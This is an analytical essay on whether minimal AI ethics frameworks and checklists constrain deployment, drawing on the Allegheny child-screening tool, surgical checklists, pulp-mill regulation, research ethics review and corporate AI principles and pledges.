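# Minimal ethics checklists in AI governance: why they persist and whether they constrain deployment

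## What a minimal ethics framework is and what it would mean for one to constrain

A minimal ethics framework is a set of minimum conditions for building or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The people in charge treat meeting them as enough to go ahead. Since about 2016, companies and governments have written many such frameworks: statements of principle, checklists, statistical tests for bias, legal risk categories and, for the most advanced models, limits on dangerous abilities. People disagree about what these frameworks achieve. They might stop a harmful system or make a careless developer take more care, but they might also add only paperwork or give a careful developer a reason to do less.

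An early case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in August 2016. The tool is a statistical model that helps staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. For each phoned-in report, it uses county records about the people named in the call to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The department asked two academics to review the ethics of the plan. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) considered nine topics: consent, information about other family members, errors, stigma, racial disparity, staff training, whether useful help exists for the families the model flags, monitoring, and resources. They concluded that using the tool was "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations.

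Those recommendations were sensible and fairly soft. They said the county should train its staff, show scores only to people who need them, keep monitoring the tool, and not treat it as a chance to cut the child protection budget. Dare and Gambrill noted that Black children were almost three times more likely than white children to have contact with the child welfare system, and that a model built on child welfare records could reinforce any bias in them. They still accepted the tool, largely because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and, they expected, to help rather than punishment. They gave no figure for how large a racial gap would be too large.

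The department, which had commissioned the review, agreed with its conclusions in *Response to Ethical Analysis by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services* (2017). The review was probably done before launch and published later. Both documents are dated April 2017, eight months after launch, but Dare and Gambrill describe the tool in the future tense, and Allegheny County DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists ethical review among the steps before launch. The county might have trained its staff and monitored the tool without any ethicists, so a verdict of "appropriate" doesn't show whether the nine headings constrained anything.

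### Five kinds of condition

A threshold criterion is a condition with a pass mark. The kinds in use differ mainly in where the pass mark comes from and who decides whether a system has reached it.

| Criterion | What passing means | Who usually sets it | Who usually judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system fits a general aim, such as fairness | A company, government or professional body | The team building the system |
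| Checklist item | The answer to a specific question is satisfactory | A company, public agency or conference | The team, or reviewers whom its organisation picks |
| Numerical ratio | A calculated figure falls on the right side of a line | A regulator or legislature | Whoever runs the calculation, sometimes an outside auditor |
| Risk tier | The system meets the duties of its legal class | A legislature | The developer first, a regulator later |
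| Capability threshold | The model falls below a stated level of dangerous ability, or has the safeguards for that level | The company that builds the model | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers |

A principle largely leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as passing. For example, two officials could read the UK government's guidance on using AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and both claim to have followed it. A ratio leaves less room for judgment. New York City's law on hiring tools relies on the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so two people with the same data should get the same number. Risk tiers, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, give all systems in a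 class the same duties, so much of the argument shifts to which class a system belongs in.

Capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies link levels of dangerous ability to safeguards for their most advanced models. Even when a threshold sounds exact, it can be hard to judge whether a model has crossed it. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this argument. The lowest answer available on the key question was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the odds at 1% would have given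 the same answer as one who put them at 45%. Five people at first gave some other answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. METR, an evaluation group, judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use.

Anthropic's survey was a self-assessment, in which the developer or user of a system judges whether that system meets the conditions. In an audit, someone other than the responsible team checks the system or organisation against stated criteria. The Allegheny review falls between the two, because Dare and Gambrill were outsiders but the department they were reviewing had hired them. An audit doesn't guarantee much by itself. The law article *Against AI Half Measures* objects that policymakers often treat accountability as synonymous with audits, assessments, certifications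 and similar procedures. An organisation can carry out all of these without changing its practice, which is called symbolic compliance.

### When a minimum binds

A small model helps to separate the possibilities. Put each developer's care (its testing, training, safeguards and so on) on a single scale. Without a rule, a developer would choose level *s*. A rule then sets a minimum, *m*. If the developer obeys and otherwise carries on as before, its new level is the larger of the two:

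care under the rule = max(*s*, *m*)

The minimum, *m*, constrains a developer only when it is above the developer's current level, *s*. A developer at 7 that signs up to a minimum of 4 does not have to change anything.

If ten developers have care levels 1, 2, 3, up to 10, their average is 5.5. A minimum of 4 raises the bottom three by 3, 2 and 1 points, a total of 6, so the average rises to 6.1.

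That calculation assumes that developers above the minimum don't react to it. A ceiling effect occurs when developers who would have done more fall back towards the minimum because it exists. The six developers above 4 are a combined 21 points above it. If each closes half its distance, the group loses 10.5 points and the average drops to 5.05, lower than with no rule at all, even though all ten developers would pass an inspection. The rule lowers average care once the developers above the minimum close more than 6/21, or about 29%, of the distance.

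Whether a minimum raises the average depends heavily on how high it is set. With a minimum of 2, only one developer has to improve, by one point, while eight others could lose a total of 36 points, so a drift of 3% is enough to cancel the gain. With a minimum of 6 or more, everyone ends up at 6 or higher, so the average cannot fall below 5.5 however far the careful developers drift. If most of the harm comes from the worst developer, moving it from 1 to 4 may justify some decline among the most careful developers, even if the average falls.

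Firms above the minimum may lower their standards for psychological or organisational reasons. For example, a manager who wants to cut testing can point to the published minimum. Experiments on minimum requirements outside AI bear on this explanation. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that purely rational firms can produce a similar result. In its model, one firm builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The decline starts with the general-purpose firm, because a specialist that stays in the market still follows the rule above, choosing the larger of the legal floor and the level it would have picked anyway.

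Suppose the two firms split revenue evenly and every cost and revenue parameter equals 1. Without regulation, the formulas give a safety level of 0.25 from the general-purpose developer, which the specialist raises to 0.5. Now a regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The general-purpose developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell the product and can still make a small profit. The finished product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The general-purpose developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

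Laufer and colleagues prove that, when safety is the model's only attribute, some weak floor on the specialist backfires in this way whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, but a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot. Floors on both firms can leave both better off. With floors of 0.5 and 1 in the same example, safety doubles and both profits rise, because each firm can count on the other to do its part. These results are theoretical, assume perfect enforcement and use no data from real companies, but they give a reason to worry most about minimums set just below what developers already do.

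### What would count as evidence

The most important outcome is a deployment effect, meaning a change in what a developer released, to whom, or when. Frameworks also produce weaker outcomes that are easy to mistake for deployment effects.

The weakest form of constraint is a changed document. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants in its survey believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that one of them had never directly answered the key question. METR expected the company to correct its report. The correction would improve the record, but Anthropic had already released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of safeguards in the company's own framework.

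A stronger outcome is a change to the system itself. British police use face recognition software to search a national database. An independent test by the National Physical Laboratory, commissioned by the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs learned of this in September 2024 and raised the confidence score the software needed before it would suggest a match, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about losing investigative leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to police documents cited by the Guardian and repeated in DESIblitz,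 an online magazine. Because such changes can be reversed, any claim that a rule altered a system needs a date and preferably a later check.

Narrowing or delaying a release is a stronger outcome still, and stopping it is the strongest. Microsoft restricted its voice-mimicry software and IBM turned down a client's request for an advanced face recognition system, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021). Google's cloud unit rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI in deciding whom to lend money to, after weeks of internal discussion in 2020, as Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) also reported. These decisions appear to be real constraints, but the accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, and panels of senior staff made the decisions using their judgement. A panel that can reject a project for any reason differs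 from a list of minimum conditions, even if the panel consults such a list.

The order from document to stopped release reflects how strong the evidence is that something constrained a developer, not how good the decision was. Dare and Gambrill, for example, thought that refusing to use the most accurate tool would raise serious ethical problems of its own.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Projects abandoned early rarely appear in public records. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of abandoned systems. The system was already in use in 85% of these cases, and ethical concerns played a part in 81. In its survey, practitioners described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the respondent's view, should have abandoned. Ethical concerns came up in 3 of these, technical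 or other development problems in 14, and a lack of resources in 9.

The survey is tiny, with 28 eligible respondents, and I would not lean on the exact proportions.

The contrast between the two sources is still informative. Incident databases mostly record systems that caused public controversy, so ethical concerns dominate them. They would rarely record a framework's success in stopping a bad idea at the proposal stage.

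The stated reason for withdrawing a system can also mislead. Chappidi and Singh describe the withdrawal of Alpaca, a Stanford language model. Critics faulted the model for spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson attributed the withdrawal to the cost of keeping it running. Some deployments are also stopped only locally, as when Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

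Even official regulators can lack basic facts. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias in the police facial recognition software more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

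Developers who adopt a rule also differ from those who do not, which makes the rule's effect hard to measure. If the minimum of 4 in the ten-developer example were voluntary and only the seven developers already at 4 or above signed up, the signatories would average 7 and the other three would average 2. A researcher comparing the groups would find a 5-point gap, none of it caused by the minimum. A company's public support for a rule is also a weak guide to the rule's effect. The company may back a minimum because it already meets it or, as the model by Laufer and colleagues suggests, because the rule would constrain its business partners.

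All of this depends on what the developer would have done without the framework, which nobody observes but researchers can sometimes estimate. Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial of its screening tool, mainly for practical reasons, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared how decisions about Black and white children changed after the county introduced the tool. Before then, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to open an investigation when a report involved a Black child than when it involved a white child. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 31%. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had built the tool. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, examined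 the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and concluded that it could produce inequities.

Both assessments concern the tool, not the ethics review. To learn what effect the nine headings had, a researcher would need a similar county that built the same tool without an ethics review. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon halted its use of a child welfare algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and that California dropped plans for a similar tool partly for the same reason. Dare and Gambrill had also considered racial disparity, and Allegheny went ahead. These are the nearest comparisons, but the agencies had different tools and faced different pressures, so they cannot show whether the review made the difference.

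## What minimum standards and checklists did before AI ethics

Medicine, environmental law and employment law relied on minimum standards long before AI developers did. Researchers measured the effects of these standards in a few cases, and some of the best evidence comes from surgery.

### The surgical safety checklist

In June 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to reduce deaths from surgery. It aimed to identify minimum standards of care that would suit any country, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. One result was a 19-item checklist that the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most of the items are basic. Team members check that they have the right patient, introduce themselves, confirm that the patient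 has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges and needles.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. The UK's National Patient Safety Agency soon told every hospital in England and Wales to adopt the checklist by February 2010. In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry introduced public reporting of how often each hospital used a checklist.

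Ontario's hospitals did not see the same result. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

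One likely reason is that many teams did not use the checklist properly. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial on the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). The surgeon Atul Gawande, who had helped develop the checklist, also doubted them. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he pointed to the UK, where almost every hospital said it had adopted the checklist but observers saw teams follow the critical steps in only 9% of cases.

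*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reviewed video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations performed in one operating room in 2021. The teams always held the checklist's first two pauses and held the last one 80% of the time. The patients' electronic records showed that the teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%.

It is less clear that completing every item saves lives. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Patients with a completed checklist had less than a quarter of the odds of dying compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those with a partly completed checklist did no better than before. But a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that such differences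 between patients explain much of the gap.

In the original trial, Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But complications also fell at two hospitals where that share did not change. The hospital with the biggest improvement, where complications dropped from 21.4% to 5.5%, gave no patient all six steps, before or after. It did start giving antibiotics on time in 96% of cases instead of 30%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Counting only complete sets of steps would have missed this improvement. At the other hospital, in a high-income country, 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7%. The new team briefings may explain that drop, but the researchers could not measure how well teams followed them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because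 they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

Gawande also argued that deaths in the Ontario study were so rare, partly because a fifth of the operations were on eyes, that it could easily have missed a real benefit. That is fair for a modest benefit, but not for one as large as the near-halving of deaths in the original trial. The Ontario study's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

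Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after they adopted it, although Ontario's figures include many minor operations. A review of 25 studies, summarised by the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, found that complications fell in poorer settings but found no apparent benefit in developed countries. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if a minimum standard changes practice only in hospitals that were below it.

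Programmes that trained surgical teams have had better results. Gawande cites one in 74 US veterans' hospitals that centred on a day of team training, where deaths fell by 18%. AJMC, a managed-care publication, reports that hospitals in a voluntary South Carolina programme cut their death rate by 22% relative to the state's other hospitals, while earlier pilots without the training had not reduced deaths. Part of that 22% could reflect which hospitals volunteered, since they may have been improving anyway. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some special intervention or educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training and relied on hospitals to report their own compliance.

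The checklist probably helps when a team lacks a basic habit and someone makes sure the team acquires it. Requiring teams to report that they used the checklist is a much weaker intervention.

### Can a minimum make people do less?

The minimum studied in Ontario may have changed too little. The ceiling effect is a separate concern, and economists have tested something close to it in the laboratory.

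Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, had pairs of people play a game. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and decided how many to give the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or let the agent give any amount. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

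With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 12 points on average, compared with about 25 when the principal set no minimum. With a minimum of 10, the average fell from about 23 to about 18. With a minimum of 20, it rose from about 17 to about 25, because the minimum was high enough to raise the giving of the many agents who would have given less. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. The pattern fits the earlier example of the ten developers, where few people had to do more to meet a low minimum and many could do less and still meet it.

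The strength of the effect remains in doubt. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) repeated the low and medium treatments three times, with 364 participants, and got results that "largely conflict" with the original, mostly finding small costs. The cost may also depend on how the minimum is set, since players who agree on one beforehand often give no less. Applying the result to AI is a further problem, because in the game a particular person chooses not to trust another. A law that covers a whole industry doesn't single anyone out, so a company has less reason to take offence.

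Effort can also fall through moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a real job. When the employer introduced corporate social responsibility, or efforts to benefit society beyond its ordinary business, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the workers were short-term hires from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

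Other evidence points the opposite way. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found that social responsibility made full-time US workers say they were less willing to lie to their employer, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual shirking. Still, List and Momeni studied workers cheating an employer, which is different from a company publishing ethics principles and then testing its products less, so their experiment does not show that AI ethics checklists make companies careless.

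### Pulp mills that went beyond the law

Companies also sometimes do far more than a minimum requires. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) studied 14 pulp mills in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, using water pollution data and interviews with managers, regulators and activists. The mills generally met their permits, and their discharges of two main types of pollutant were usually well below the permitted levels.

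Some of that gap could be a safety margin, since a mill that aims exactly at its limit will sometimes exceed it. But the mills also differed greatly. On the standard measure of organic pollution, the three cleanest discharged 23% as much as the three dirtiest. Stricter enforcement did not explain the differences. American regulators had a reputation for tougher, more legalistic enforcement, yet American mills were as likely to be in the worse half of the sample as the better.

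Local pressure explained more. Kagan and colleagues compare two mills in the same US state, under the same laws and agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a sizeable city, in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met activist groups two or three times a month. The other was the main employer in a small, isolated town. The city mill discharged much less organic pollution, even though its owner was smaller and had less money. Another manager told the researchers, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* calls the public's expectations a company's "social licence" and examines how it works, including through the company's reputation and the threat of tighter regulation.

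Managers' attitudes mattered too. The researchers sorted the mills by management style, from reluctant compliers to "true believers", and mills with more committed managers generally polluted less, with a correlation of 0.76 for organic pollution. They judged commitment partly by what managers had done, such as training staff and auditing their own plants, so the correlation isn't surprising.

Cost limited what even committed managers could do. One mill tried bleaching its pulp without any chlorine, lost too much money and gave up.

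The legal minimum still mattered. The biggest reductions came from expensive equipment, which companies often bought because they expected stricter rules. With a rule in place, the leading companies also knew that their competitors would have to spend the same money. The permits also gave activists and investors a benchmark, since a mill that broke its permit was easy to criticise.

The study shows that a ceiling effect isn't inevitable, but it can't rule one out, because nobody knows how clean the best mills would have been without permits. The sample may also make the industry look better than it was, because it included only mills that agreed to cooperate, and the study notes that the worst performers are apt to refuse. Like the mills, AI companies face activists, investors and the prospect of tighter rules. But neighbours can smell a pulp mill and regulators can sample its water, whereas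 outsiders often can't tell how carefully an AI company has tested a model.

### Why minimal rules last

Sociologists and accounting scholars have offered three explanations for why organisations often keep rules that have little effect.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures to look legitimate. Funders, professional bodies and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain offices and procedures. Having them makes it easier to get money and support, whether or not they improve the organisation's work. Because the procedures may interfere with that work, staff keep the two separate and managers avoid inspecting closely, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

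If they are right, a procedure should spread fastest among organisations that depend on outside approval, even where it solves no problem of theirs. Organisations should follow it less in practice than on paper, and evidence that it doesn't work should rarely lead them to drop it. It would count against the account if organisations mainly adopted a procedure where they had the problem it addresses, or abandoned it once studies showed that it didn't work. The surgical checklist is a difficult test. As the account predicts, the UK's National Health Service launched a nationwide programme within weeks of the eight-hospital trial, before anyone had repeated it, and surgeons were still using the list years after the Ontario study. But the original trial was a good reason to adopt the list, and the results from hospitals with training are a reason to keep it.

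Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how a company's own procedures can become the legal standard. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

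Edelman's account predicts that when laws are vague, companies invent a form of compliance, the form becomes common, and courts or regulators accept it as sufficient. An employer with a grievance procedure should then do better in court than an equally unfair employer without one. The account would be weakened if judges had examined how employers handled complaints and ruled against those whose policies existed only on paper. Good evidence that the procedures reduced discrimination would also weaken it, because the judges' trust would then have been reasonable.

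In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor usually can't observe the work or lacks the expertise to judge it, and so checks whether the organisation has a system for controlling the work and records to prove it. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can check. When something goes wrong despite a clean audit, people tend to blame that particular audit and call for a better one, so auditing continues even after audits fail.

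Power's account implies that records will improve faster than the work they describe, and that scandals will lead to more auditing. In the surgical video study, electronic records showed almost twice as many completed items as the recordings did, which fits the first prediction. Power's account would be weaker if audited scores closely matched independent observation, or if auditors regularly exposed bad practice behind good records. The video study also suggests direct observation as a remedy, since watching the operations was enough to reveal the gap.

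All three accounts can be true of the same rule, but each implies a different fix. If a company keeps an ethics checklist to impress the public, better public information might help. If the checklist protects the company in court, judges would need to ask for proof that it works. If auditors accept the completed form, they need access to the system and its results.

A rule can also last because it is cheap and might work. Haynes and colleagues report that introducing the surgical checklist was neither slow nor costly, so a hospital manager who has read both the eight-hospital trial and the Ontario study might sensibly keep it because it may save a life. An organisation that kept an expensive procedure after learning that it did nothing would be better evidence for the three accounts.

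### Research ethics review

AI principles draw more directly on the ethics of research on people. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Two years later, Congress set up a commission. Its Belmont Report, published in 1979, set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. The report tied each principle to a practical requirement: researchers should obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and choose their subjects fairly. AI ethics documents later borrowed much of this vocabulary, often by way of medical ethics.

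They less often adopted the enforcement. In the US, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board before it begins. A board must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can require changes or refuse approval, whereas many AI ethics panels have no power to stop a project. The general principles leave plenty of room for judgement, but the review board has to make that judgement before the research starts.

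It is hard to say how well boards use this power. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three boards a plan for testing a fictitious surgical gel on people. Two rejected it, and the third, a commercial board, approved it. The test was tiny, but it shows that boards can refuse a dangerous study and that a determined applicant may find a board that will approve it. In *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), Abbott and Grady found plenty of evidence that boards treat similar studies differently, but very little on whether boards protect the people being studied.

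The rules also cover only what they define as research. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the surgical checklist to different units in random order and compared the results. According to *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials*, the regional ethics committee classed it as an improvement to clinical services, so the researchers needed neither ethics approval nor patients' consent. A technology company can fall outside the rules altogether. In 2012 Facebook changed what almost 690,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether other people's emotions affected their own. Cornell University researchers helped to design the study and analyse the results. Cornell's review board decided that the project did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself, for its own purposes.

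## Principles documents and use pledges, from 2016

From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the UK together produced 34, while no African or South American country had issued one independently.

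### What the lists had in common

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice or fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6.

The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. Those that called for transparency differed on what companies should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and investments in AI. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A company could endorse transparency, publish a tool that explains its model's outputs, and refuse an audit without contradicting its own principles.

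*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, and Hagendorff suggested that these had become the "minimal requirements" for an ethically sound system. The published version covered 22 documents and ranked the principles similarly, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

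Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles were the ones engineers could most easily turn into mathematics. Fairness can be expressed as a statistical test, for example, and several technology companies already offered software for finding bias. These principles were probably also popular because data protection and anti-discrimination laws in Europe and the United States already required much of the same work, so a law-abiding company had largely met the minimum they set.

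The guidelines covered subjects with no technical fix much less often. Only one of the 21 discussed hidden costs such as low-paid data labelling and energy use, and two discussed protection for whistleblowers. Only the Montréal Declaration, a code released by the city's university, discussed democratic control of AI. Hagendorff also wrote that none of them discussed existential threats, but the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list that he included, call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

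Microsoft's principles ran to 75 words, while the guidelines from IEEE, an engineering body, ran to more than 108,000. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the documents, and those two contained few. He asked whether such guidelines affect the decisions of people working in AI, and answered, "No, most often not."

### Does a code change what developers do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories that each posed an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and found no effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

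A sample of 168 could easily miss a small effect, and the participants had nothing at stake. The experiment also tested only whether people choose better after reading a code. A code might also work when an engineer cites it in a meeting to object to a project, or when a journalist quotes it after the company breaks it. Both depend on someone being willing to complain and someone else having a reason to listen.

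In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt observed that AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He argued that these principles have supports in medicine that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers usually work for companies that answer to shareholders, and the people their systems affect may want something different. Medicine has a long history as a profession, and doctors learn its codes and norms in training, whereas people come to AI from many fields and need no licence. Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases to help them turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. A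 doctor who behaves badly can be sued or lose the right to practise, while a developer who ignores a company's AI principles usually risks neither.

Medicine's record suggests that these supports aren't enough. Government doctors ran the Tuskegee study despite their profession's long ethical tradition, and Ontario's hospitals had all four supports when they reported their doubtful figures for checklist use.

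Not all four seem necessary, either. The cleaner pulp mills had no professional duty to their neighbours, yet regulators and local activists could hold them to account. One example can't settle the matter, but it suggests that accountability matters more than shared aims or a long tradition. If so, principles could constrain AI developers without AI development becoming a profession like medicine, but someone would have to be able to check the developers' work and impose consequences for failures.

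### The expert group's red lines and Google's council

Two episodes in the spring of 2019 damaged the reputation of AI principles. The first involved 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed to write ethics guidelines. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the process in a newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019).

According to Metzinger, he and a colleague from industry were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included autonomous weapons that kill without human control and state scoring of citizens. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked them to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, listed such uses as "critical concerns".

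This account comes from one disappointed member, but the published text is consistent with it. The change mattered because a red line is a limit that a system must not cross. With only a concern listed, a company could build a citizen-scoring system, record that it had considered the concern, and still say it had followed the guidelines.

The second, shorter episode began on 26 March 2019, when Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

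The council could only have given advice, so its closure removed no check on any product. It lasted nine days, which was too short to show whether Google would have listened to it. Google's internal panels left some decisions to examine, such as the rejection of the lending project in 2020. As an outside body, the council might have been more independent than those panels, but Google had chosen its members and could dissolve it at will.

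### Ethics washing, and the reply

Critics call it ethics washing when a company or government publishes principles mainly to look responsible and put off regulation. Hagendorff made a version of this charge, arguing that companies use voluntary commitments to persuade legislators that no specific laws are needed. His example was the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. He wrote that companies could point to their membership whenever they wanted to stifle talk of serious regulation.

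Some companies surely had such motives. It is much harder to show that the tactic worked, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without the principles.

Defenders of principles documents reply that the documents helped prepare for legislation, and Europe is their best example. The expert group's guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned several of these into legal duties for high-risk systems, and its preamble refers to the guidelines by name. Some of the red lines also returned. In June 2019, two months after the softened guidelines appeared, the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the Act now prohibits some kinds of social scoring. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons.

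The reply is fairly convincing about the law's content but weaker on whether the law would have existed without the guidelines, since the EU had already regulated data protection and might well have turned to AI anyway. The softening may also have done harm, because the Act's ban on social scoring began to apply only in February 2025, almost six years after the expert group dropped its red lines.

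### Pledges specific enough to break

It is difficult to tell when a company has broken a promise to be fair. Three AI companies have made promises that are easier to check, roughly that they will not sell to the military.

Google's AI principles came out of a staff protest against Project Maven, a programme in which the company helped the US defence department use AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter opposing the work, and some resigned. Google said in June that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published the principles soon afterwards. Most were general, but the document also listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

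The pledge seems to have affected deployment. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a defence department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. In December it announced it would hold back a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

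The pledge was limited from the start. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a cloud contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus, which some Google staff opposed.

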